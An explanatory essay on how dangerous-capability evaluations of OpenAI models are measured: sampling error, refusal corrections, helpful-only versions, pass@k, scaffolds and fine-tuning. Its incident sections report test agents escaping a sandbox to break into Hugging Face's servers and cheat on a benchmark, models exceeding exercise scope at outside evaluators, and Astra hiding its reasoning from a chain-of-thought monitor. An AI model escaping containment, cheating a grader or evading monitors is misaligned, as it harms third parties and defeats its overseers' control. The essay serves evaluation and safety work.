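Comparing two versions is hard because test scores vary by chance. Suppose a checkpoint answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly. A different 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Here that is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 4.9 percentage points.

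If testers compare two versions using an independent run for each, both scores have an error of about 4.9 points, and the difference between them has an error of √(4.9² + 4.9²), or about 6.9 points. Suppose the later version is really 4 points better. That gain is smaller than the typical error in measuring it, and the better version would get the lower score more than a quarter of the time. By the usual statistical standard, testers would need a gap of nearly 14 points to rule out chance, and they would see one that large less than one time in ten.

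A finding of "no significant difference" on 100 questions is weak evidence that two versions are equally capable. One version could still be better by enough to cross a threshold that the other falls just below.

Testers can reduce the error by giving both versions the same questions. Suppose both versions get the same 36 questions right and the same 52 wrong. The later version alone gets another 8 right, and the earlier version alone gets another 4. The scores are still 44% and 40%, but the versions disagreed on only 12 questions. The standard error of the difference is √(12 − 4²/100)/100, or about 3.4 points, half what it was. Adding questions also reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many. The table gives the standard error of the difference in percentage points, assuming the same rate of disagreement.

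| | 100 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent questions for each version | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Same questions for both versions | 3.4 | 1.7 |

A 4-point gain is more than twice the error only if both versions answer the same 400 questions. If each version answered an independent set, testers would need roughly 2,400 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

OpenAI's tests are often smaller than this. Its test of fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures has 108 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% in July and 44.14% in August. If the questions are treated as a random sample, each score has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The August figure matches 143 correct answers out of 324, so OpenAI probably asked each question three times. Repetition reduces the effect of luck on individual answers, but the test still covers only 108 questions. The two scores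 make a large improvement unlikely but don't rule out one of a few points, and a reader would need the answers to each question to say more.

OpenAI gave a related warning that the confidence intervals in the o3 card can be too narrow on small tests, especially for problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. The intervals account for how a model's answers vary when it repeats the same problem, but not fully for how problems differ from one another.

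OpenAI sometimes attributes a fall in score to noise. On its 60-question test of practical know-how for biological weapons, the best GPT-5.6 score, 84.1%, was lower than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI suggested that the test was too easy to separate the models and that the difference might be due to chance. That seems reasonable, since the standard error is almost 5 points, but chance could also hide a real rise of a few points.

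Scores are also harder to compare when the test questions change. The security company Irregular tests models on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. In the July card, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. In the Astra card, the comparison figure for the same model is 34 of 226, or 15%. The set of challenges had changed, and OpenAI cautions that comparison figures may come from later versions of a model, so it's hard to say how much of the rise, if any, came from a change in the model.

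Pass-or-fail results are even less stable. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. On a scenario about getting past a firewall, GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and the August checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. These differences could be due to chance rather than changes in skill. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time, so two identical models with that success rate would get different results in about half of all comparisons.

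### When an earlier result carries over

An old result is safest to reuse when the model scored far below the threshold. In a test of designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol's designs beat those of a freely available program 13.7% of the time in July and 12.55% in August. OpenAI's warning mark was 90%, so a sampling error of a few points doesn't matter. The margin is smaller in the test of laboratory procedures, where the warning mark is 54% and the August score was about 10 points below it. If that run happened to score 5 points too low, a real gain of another 5 points would be enough to reach the mark.

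OpenAI had a better reason for skipping one biology test in August. It judged that set of three tests by the majority result, and the model had already scored below the threshold on two, so the third couldn't change the overall finding. Running it would still have given one more comparison between the July and August versions.

OpenAI had less reason to skip all the self-improvement tests. It said the new Sol had similar capabilities to the July version "across several intelligence evaluations", but it didn't name those evaluations or give the scores. A model can score the same on general tests and still get better at debugging research code. Skipping the tests was probably harmless in this case, because Astra, a stronger model, also came out below High in self-improvement a month later.

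OpenAI also applies one model's results to others. When it ruled out Critical cyber ability in GPT-5.6 Sol, it extended the finding to Terra and Luna, which are smaller and did worse on related tests. It later skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a small model released after Astra, because that model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High. This argument is good if the lower scores reflect lower ability, but weaker if they reflect refusals. OpenAI notes elsewhere in the card that GPT-6 Luna may refuse more broadly, including legitimate requests.

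The easiest way to check a new version of the same model is to run the old and new versions on the same questions and look at every question where they differ. The testers should decide beforehand how large a gain would matter. If the results rule out a gain of that size, the longer expert studies probably don't need to be repeated. A full retest is needed if the comparison shows a clear rise, if the old score was close to the threshold, or if the new training targeted the dangerous skill or something that contributes to it, such as coding. A new scaffold or a longer thinking time can also make a full retest necessary, even if the model hasn't changed.

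The comparison also needs a test hard enough that scores can still rise noticeably. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's set of hacking puzzles in July and 97.06% in August. Those scores are so close to the maximum that even a large gain in ability would barely have raised them. When scores are this high, testers need harder tasks before they can conclude that nothing has changed.

An evaluator with time to repeat only one expert test on a later checkpoint should probably choose one that the earlier checkpoint nearly passed, because a slightly better model might pass it. For example, UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated 23-step attack on a company network. The model reached step 21 in three of ten attempts but never finished. GPT-5.5 had reached the same step in one of ten attempts.

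## Removing refusals before testing

Whichever checkpoint OpenAI picks, the model will probably refuse some tasks in a test of dangerous abilities, and each refusal counts as a failure. If a model refuses a share *r* of the tasks and solves a share *p* of the rest, its observed score is *p*(1 − *r*). For example, a model that refuses 25% of the tasks and solves 44% of the rest scores 0.44 × 0.75, or 33%.

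The formula holds whichever tasks the model refuses. But if testers divide 33% by 0.75 and conclude that the model would have scored 44% had it tried every task, they are correct only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks at the same rate. It often won't, because developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, and those may also be the hardest.

Out of 100 tasks, this model solved 33, failed 42 and refused 25. Without more information, testers know only that its true score is between 33%, if it would have failed all 25 refused tasks, and 58%, if it would have solved them all.

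### Correcting the score afterwards

OpenAI counts refusals as correct in all its tests for the High threshold in biology to get the top of the range of possible scores, as it did in the test of weapons know-how. SecureBio leaves out the refused questions, which assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered. The table applies both methods to Astra. OpenAI published the scores with refusals counted as wrong and as right, and the scores with refusals left out are calculated from those.

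| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Warning mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical know-how for biological weapons | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Only on the know-how test does the treatment of refusals decide whether Astra reaches the warning mark.

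Counting refusals as correct is a cautious way to judge a single model, but it works poorly for comparing models. Suppose two models could each answer 60 out of 100 questions if they tried, and each model's refusals are spread evenly across the questions it can and can't answer. One refuses 5 questions, so it scores 57% if refusals count as wrong and 62% if they count as correct. The other refuses 30, so it scores 42% and 72%. The second model looks much weaker by the first method and much stronger by the second, though the two are equally able.

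Something like this happened with Astra, which refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the tests. OpenAI attributes the very large increases in some of Astra's biology scores mostly to safety training. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, also treats the few large increases as likely artifacts of the correction, and its author lowered their estimate of Astra's abilities.

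Developers can also change a model's refusal rate late in its development. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that, after finding that those two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Such an adjustment could raise or lower a capability score without changing the model's capabilities.

SecureBio's method has a different weakness. If two models refuse different questions, it scores them on different sets of questions. On WCB, one of SecureBio's question sets, Astra got 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 67.6%. Astra may be worse at those questions, or it may have refused more of the ones it would have got right.

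Both corrections also depend on spotting the refusals, which OpenAI does with automated probes. Open refusals are easy to recognise, but a deliberately vague answer can look like one from a model that doesn't know. If the probes miss enough of these vague answers, even the score that counts refusals as correct could be too low.

### Getting the model to attempt everything

Avoiding refusals would be better than correcting for them. Testers can reword a task to make its legitimate purpose clear, or replace the dangerous material with something harmless that requires similar skills. For example, one of OpenAI's newer biology tests asks the model to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Rewording leaves the model unchanged, but it may make the task easier or harder. If testers use a harmless substitute, they also have to judge how well the skill would carry over to the dangerous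 task.

Testers can also switch off the filters around the model. This is quick and doesn't affect the model's ability, but it leaves its trained refusals in place. When SecureBio tested Astra with OpenAI's production classifiers off, Astra still sometimes refused, and SecureBio excluded those refusals from its scores.

The most thorough option is to train a separate version that doesn't refuse, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only". A developer might make one by leaving out the refusal training, or by training the finished model further until it stops refusing. Either way, the result is a slightly different model, and the change in training could affect more than its refusals.

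OpenAI used a refusal-free version of Astra in several tests for the Critical threshold in biology. In a test that involved predicting which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, it scored 0.45 and the ordinary version scored 0.42, both below the warning mark of 0.75. In the test on the evolving virus, where lower scores are better, the refusal-free version scored 12.58 and the ordinary version scored 13.13, while the warning mark was 9.40. The ordinary version did better on the protein-function test described earlier. Neither version was consistently ahead, and the gaps between them were small compared with their distance from the warning marks.

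Refusals also can't explain every disappointing result. Both versions of Astra scored zero on the retired protein-binding test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Sol also beat both versions at predicting the virus's evolution, with a score of 11.35. Removing refusals doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the task or the test is poor.

A developer could check whether the refusal-free version is as capable as the released one by giving both harmless tasks in a related field, which neither has reason to refuse. If the refusal-free version did worse on ordinary programming, for instance, its hacking scores would probably be too low. OpenAI doesn't report such a check for Astra. It also doesn't say how often the refusal-free version still refused, so readers can't tell whether refusals were "negligible", as version 2 requires.

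OpenAI also doesn't report refusal-free scores for the four tests in the table, although it had a refusal-free version. Running the know-how test on that version could have produced a single measurement instead of a range from 63% to 90%.

### Refusals in Astra's hacking tests

OpenAI's system card for Astra does not mention a refusal-free version in the cybersecurity tests. When OpenAI announced its first results on 1 September, it said they reflected Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. Daybreak Blue is a programme that gives vetted security workers a version with fewer refusals for defensive work.

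The results depend heavily on which version is tested. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed in two kinds of security work, according to the Astra card.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

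Someone who tested only the default product would conclude that Astra could hardly write exploits. If Daybreak Blue removed every refusal and block, the formula would give a default refusal and block rate of about 97% for Astra on the exploit tasks.

But Daybreak Blue doesn't remove all refusals. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of cyber requests, though many of them were presumably outside what the programme allows. A model with trusted access is therefore a much better basis for a capability test than the default product, but it isn't the refusal-free version the policy describes.

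For Astra this probably didn't affect the outcome, since OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity anyway. It matters more for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September and rated below Critical. On a test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time and Astra 31.5%. Much of that gap is probably a real difference in skill, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks GPT-6 Sol refused, and hidden refusals are most misleading when a score is low.

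### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well several models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. In its first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) says it had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks and switched off its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum ability. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access.

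The models got out anyway and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

The main events at Hugging Face took place between 10 and 13 July. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. An alert led OpenAI staff to investigate on 19 July, and they connected it to the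 intrusion the next day.

The incident also spoiled the measurement. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer to their task by cheating, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

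The missing refusals are only part of the explanation. OpenAI had also left out the instructions and software that normally surround its products, and it wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though this may be too optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

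Staff had also missed earlier chances to intervene. One OpenAI team had seen an agent get unauthorised internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research wrote a 91-page outside analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May.

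### Similar incidents at outside evaluators

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more cases, both involving models with reduced safeguards. UK AISI had started a hacking exercise on 25 July with OpenAI's cyber classifiers disabled. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions named the simulated networks that the models could attack but didn't cover what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

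UK AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. In one of Sol's two events, it used a login token that another company's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it put attack material on a publicly accessible server, though there is no evidence that this affected anyone. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

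Irregular reported its case to OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website. Irregular paused the tests, and the affected third parties were informed.

In Irregular's case, the model attacked what it took to be the assigned target, which had little to do with refusals in the ordinary sense. A model that refused to hack anything would have left the website alone, but it would also have been useless for measuring hacking ability.

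### What safe testing costs

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This pause was in addition to the two-week halt in reinforcement learning. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training runs and tests were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

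OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and it aims to ensure that a single break-in can't open a route to the internet. It also monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, which is a small burden compared with pausing research for weeks. The figure varies a lot, but at 20%, a test that needs 1,000 hours of computing would need about 200 more.

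Engineers have to build and maintain the isolated systems, and staff have to be available to answer alerts. When the monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A refusal-free version must also be carefully guarded against theft, since a thief would have no refusals to overcome. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the July incident and restricted researchers' access to it.

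### Measuring ability without inviting an accident

Removing a model's refusals creates a dangerous version of it, but a developer needs to know what the model could do without them to decide how strong the other protections must be. Refusals that lower a test score may not stop an attacker. On a set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the time. OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models and ran the test without its other safeguards, so this is close to a worst case. Astra refused 97.3% of the same set.

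The danger also depends on what the model can access. Asking a refusal-free model 60 multiple-choice questions, with no tools or network connection, carries little risk of an accident like the one in July. OpenAI therefore had little safety reason to avoid running its refusal-free version of Astra on the know-how test. A hacking exercise that lasts for days and lets the model run code is much riskier.

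For those exercises, testers can remove the protections that lower scores and keep many of the others. Refusals and blocking filters lower scores because they make the model fail tasks it could have solved. A monitor that only observes has no such effect, at least if the model is unaware of it. In a later test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI set its safeguards to observe without intervening. The July tests ran without the monitors as well as the filters, although removing the monitors wasn't necessary for a good measurement.

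A monitor that stops a run affects the score, because a run stopped by a false alarm counts as a failure, just as a refusal does. Testers can deal with this by repeating the interrupted runs, but a model that evades its monitors is a harder problem. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning, and that monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all the attacks.

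Clear instructions help too. UK AISI later gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so its behaviour on real systems could differ. Still, the result is less reassuring than that of OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

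Isolation can also distort a measurement. UK AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it. OpenAI now runs ExploitGym entirely offline and doesn't let models install new software during a run. In August, OpenAI also announced restrictions on Astra's network and tool access in testing. These precautions make cheating and accidents less likely, but they may also lower the scores of a model that could have made good use of the restricted access and tools.

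For its most demanding tests of Astra, on a web browser and an operating system, OpenAI allowed web access and had its own experts supervise. They could step in for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the work.

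## Getting the model's best performance: settings, tools and fine-tuning

A model that attempts every task can still score well below its best. Testers can raise the score by letting the model think for longer, running it several times, giving it better tools, or training it further on the subject of the test. Each of these methods tends to cost more than the one before. OpenAI's published tests make full use of the cheapest of these methods but rarely use the most expensive.

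### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is OpenAI's name for the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. More thinking takes more computation and makes people wait longer, so OpenAI lets them choose the amount. In August 2026 it gave paying ChatGPT customers a slider that sets reasoning effort on GPT-5.6 Sol.

For that update, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning-effort setting and its capability tests at the maximum. An attacker can choose the maximum, so a capability test has to account for it. For reasoning effort, the maximum is what version 2 of the Preparedness Framework means by the "highest-capability tier of system settings". However, a refusal test at the lowest setting is little evidence of whether the model would refuse an attacker who uses the maximum.

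In the introduction to the August card, OpenAI says that running its capability tests at maximum effort gives "an upper bound of capabilities". Later in the card, it calls the scores a lower bound, because fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more capability. The later description is right, because maximum effort gives the best score only for the prompts, tools and training that the testers used.

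For the July release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed how scores changed across effort levels instead of giving a single number, which helps testers judge whether more thinking would raise the score. A model that scored 40%, 52% and 60% at low, medium and high effort would probably score higher with more. If the scores were 40%, 58% and 59%, the gains would have nearly stopped, and testers' time would be better spent on something else.

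### The Pro versions

Parallel computation is another way to use more computing power on a problem. The model works on the problem several times at once, and software picks or combines the results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel computation. Customers pay much more for this, and *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at $30 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $180 per million of output, 12 times the price of ordinary GPT-5.4.

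OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking together on 5 March 2026. OpenAI's safety report from that day, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), introduces only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected that they could find no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, which they thought was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of dangerous work.

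They had found the problem by accident. While testing another model, they spent $6,000 running the LAB-Bench biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. The scores were noticeably higher than they expected, so they looked for official results for comparison and found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

Readers soon pointed out that Pro was probably the ordinary model with extra software around it, and that OpenAI had handled Pro versions this way since o3-pro in 2025. Mahajan and a co-author added a correction but kept their recommendations, because the whole system can do more than the model alone.

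The discussion under the post quotes OpenAI's earlier explanations. For o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. For GPT-5, it treated the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro, but also ran the biology tests on Pro because the model was close to the High threshold. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had criticized the lack of an o3-pro card, arguing that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment wasn't worth the time, it should have said so.

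One participant suggested a rationale for OpenAI's approach: if a model is safe even when malicious people build scaffolds around it, it must also be safe inside OpenAI's own scaffold. This holds only if the testers used a scaffold at least as strong as Pro. Otherwise they have shown only that the model is safe when people take one answer at a time. Even customers without Pro can ask the ordinary model the same question many times and have a model choose the best answer.

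Pro fits the "highest-capability tier" clause closely, since OpenAI calls it a setting. OpenAI has published no results showing that it followed the clause for GPT-5.4 Pro. It may have run the tests privately, but there is a small sign that it didn't. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published biology scores for GPT-5.5 Pro and compared them with those of GPT-5.4 Thinking instead of GPT-5.4 Pro, the natural comparison.

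The immediate danger was probably small. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, and Mahajan and the co-author thought catastrophic misuse of Pro highly unlikely, largely because of OpenAI's classifiers. But Thinking's High rating doesn't show whether Pro was close to Critical, or close to High in self-improvement.

OpenAI was more open about GPT-5.5 Pro. It again generally used the ordinary version as a proxy, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risk. The table shows the biology results for which the card gives a Pro figure, with the warning marks OpenAI used in April 2026.

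| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Warning mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how for biological weapons, refusals excluded | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80% |
| General biochemistry, gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.35 points | 8.29 points | 30 points |
| Designing DNA sequences | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |

On the know-how test, Pro reached the mark and the ordinary version did not. The test has 60 questions, so Pro's 81.67% is 49 correct answers, only one more than the mark requires. The difference between the versions could easily be luck. The result changed nothing in practice, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. On the other three tests, both versions were so far from the mark that it didn't matter which one was used. The ordinary version seems a reasonable proxy for Pro when it falls short by 30 points, but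 a poor one when it falls short by five.

Self-improvement was the area where OpenAI still rated GPT-5.5 below High, so a higher score could have changed the rating. OpenAI's written account of the self-improvement tests covers only the ordinary version. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on one of these tests, which involved finding bugs in real research experiments at OpenAI. A Pro result would have been more informative there than on protein binding, especially as OpenAI's researchers can use as much parallel computation as the company will pay for.

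The question will come up again, since The Next Web (2026) reported that paying customers would get a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra too.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can run a model again and again without paying for Pro. Testers estimate the effect with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If they run a model n times on a task and it succeeds c times, the usual estimate is

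pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k runs picked at random all failed.

The same runs can support different headline figures, depending on whether pass@1 or pass@5 is reported. If a model succeeds in 2 runs out of 10, its pass@1 is 20%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

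With only a few runs, calculating the chance of at least one success in five attempts directly from the observed success rate gives a result that is too low on average, because it treats a rough estimate as exact. For the 20% rate, this calculation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Testers calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because they can't derive it from the average pass@1. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an average pass@1 and pass@5 of 50%. If it instead solved every task half the time, its average pass@1 would still be 50%, but its pass@5 would be about 97%.

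UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI reports in its system card, fall between these extremes. On expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 66.7% and a pass@5 of 90.5%. If it had a two-thirds chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would have been about 99.6%, so it probably rarely or never solved a few of them. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% with one attempt and 71.4% with five. GPT-5.4 with five attempts did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with one, although the margins of error are 13 to 20 points.

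OpenAI uses different numbers of attempts for different tests. In the GPT-5.5 card, a model passes a professional-level hacking puzzle if it succeeds in any of 12 attempts. For CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, OpenAI reports the success rate of a single attempt. It says its experts consider the CVE-Bench flaws fairly simple, and that consistency affects an attacker's costs and chance of getting caught. Consistency is sensible to measure, but a single-attempt score understates what an attacker who doesn't mind failing could do.

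Retries help an attacker only if they lose little by failing and can recognise a success. Both are true of someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer. Nobody else sees the failed attempts, and they can tell an exploit works when it takes control of the program. On a company's live network, the attacker can still tell when something works, but each failure may set off an alarm.

In biology, successes are much harder to recognise. If a novice asks five times why a laboratory procedure failed and gets five different answers, they may have to try each at the bench to find the right one. The single-attempt score is therefore closer to the help they would get. They could choose the most common answer, but it may be no more accurate than the answer from a single attempt. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this on the multiple-choice test of practical know-how for biological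 weapons and found no improvement. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is an OpenAI study of gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company was preparing to publish.

The same study estimates that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. This figure is extrapolated by fitting the formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the success rate of one attempt and α accounts for the model repeating the same mistake. All attempts are independent if α is 1, while 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones if α is 0.5.

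Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded group searching open-source code in private could feasibly make this many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. By that reasoning, a test of private attacks should allow hundreds of attempts rather than only 12 or 16.

### Tools and scaffolds

Giving a model tools can raise its score as much as switching to a better model. A post by Mahajan and a co-author includes results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42.7% without tools and 58.7% with them, a gain of 16 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13 points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7. The companies used different tools, so the differences in gains may reflect the tools more than the models. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't test dangerous abilities, but an evaluator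 who left out tools on a similar biology test could miss a gain of the same size.

Tools help less when a model's problem isn't a lack of information. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while solving hacking puzzles. The model still didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge. It wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output and gave up on promising approaches.

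They also tried a scaffold in which the model proposed several possible next steps and chose the best. This produced only small gains, and none of the extra methods they tried on the hacking tests added more than four percentage points. But they acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic, and they cite earlier research in which agents did better with scaffolds that tracked progress and handed parts of the job to other agents. Version 2 calls for the best scaffolds available, and a small gain from a basic one is weak evidence of how much those would help.

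OpenAI used a much stronger scaffold when it tested whether GPT-5.5 was Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, the model could pursue many lines of investigation at once for days, looking for flaws in widely used and well-defended software such as web browsers. Separate software checked its findings so that a simple crash wouldn't count as a successful attack. GPT-5.5 found some promising flaws but never built a complete working exploit, which OpenAI attributed mainly to poor judgement about which flaws were worth pursuing.

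That failure is much better evidence than a failure with basic tools would be, but it still depends on the scaffold. Better software for ranking the flaws might have made up for some of the model's poor judgement. Readers could judge this more easily if OpenAI published the score from a plain scaffold beside the score from its best one. If the better scaffold added two points, another improvement would probably not change the rating, but if it added 30, further improvements might raise the score much more. OpenAI's introduction to the results, in both the GPT-5.5 card and the August update, says only that it tried a variety of methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant.

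### What fine-tuning added to an open model

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and anyone with enough computing power can train the model further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore had its own researchers, Wallace and colleagues, act as a capable attacker might. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods on the larger version of gpt-oss, at its highest reasoning setting.

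OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, the company then trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it a mixture of public and private questions. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, reserved professional-level puzzles for the final test, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

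The comparison models were o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology comparison used a refusal-free version of o3 to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

Biology scores rose substantially. On a set of long-form questions about making a biological threat, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in published procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on the test of practical know-how but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

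Fine-tuning made little difference in hacking. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model ever succeeded without hints.

Wallace and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, and the browser didn't help with them. The model also already had extensive general training in using tools, which left less for specialised training to add.

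OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that was mostly weaker than o3 was probably below High too. This reasoning is sound for gpt-oss, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. But o3 had no specialised fine-tuning of this kind, so the study doesn't show how dangerous o3 could have become with it.

The study may also understate what fine-tuning can do. The training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no real flaws unknown to the software's makers. The researchers didn't put back the biological material OpenAI had filtered from the model's early training. A government with more money and better data could have got further.

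### Whether closed models need the same test

In 2023 OpenAI promised to run tests of this kind on all its models, but it doesn't seem to have run them on its best closed ones. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had done so only in a limited way, by fine-tuning an older, less capable model. OpenAI had not published how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after fine-tuning.

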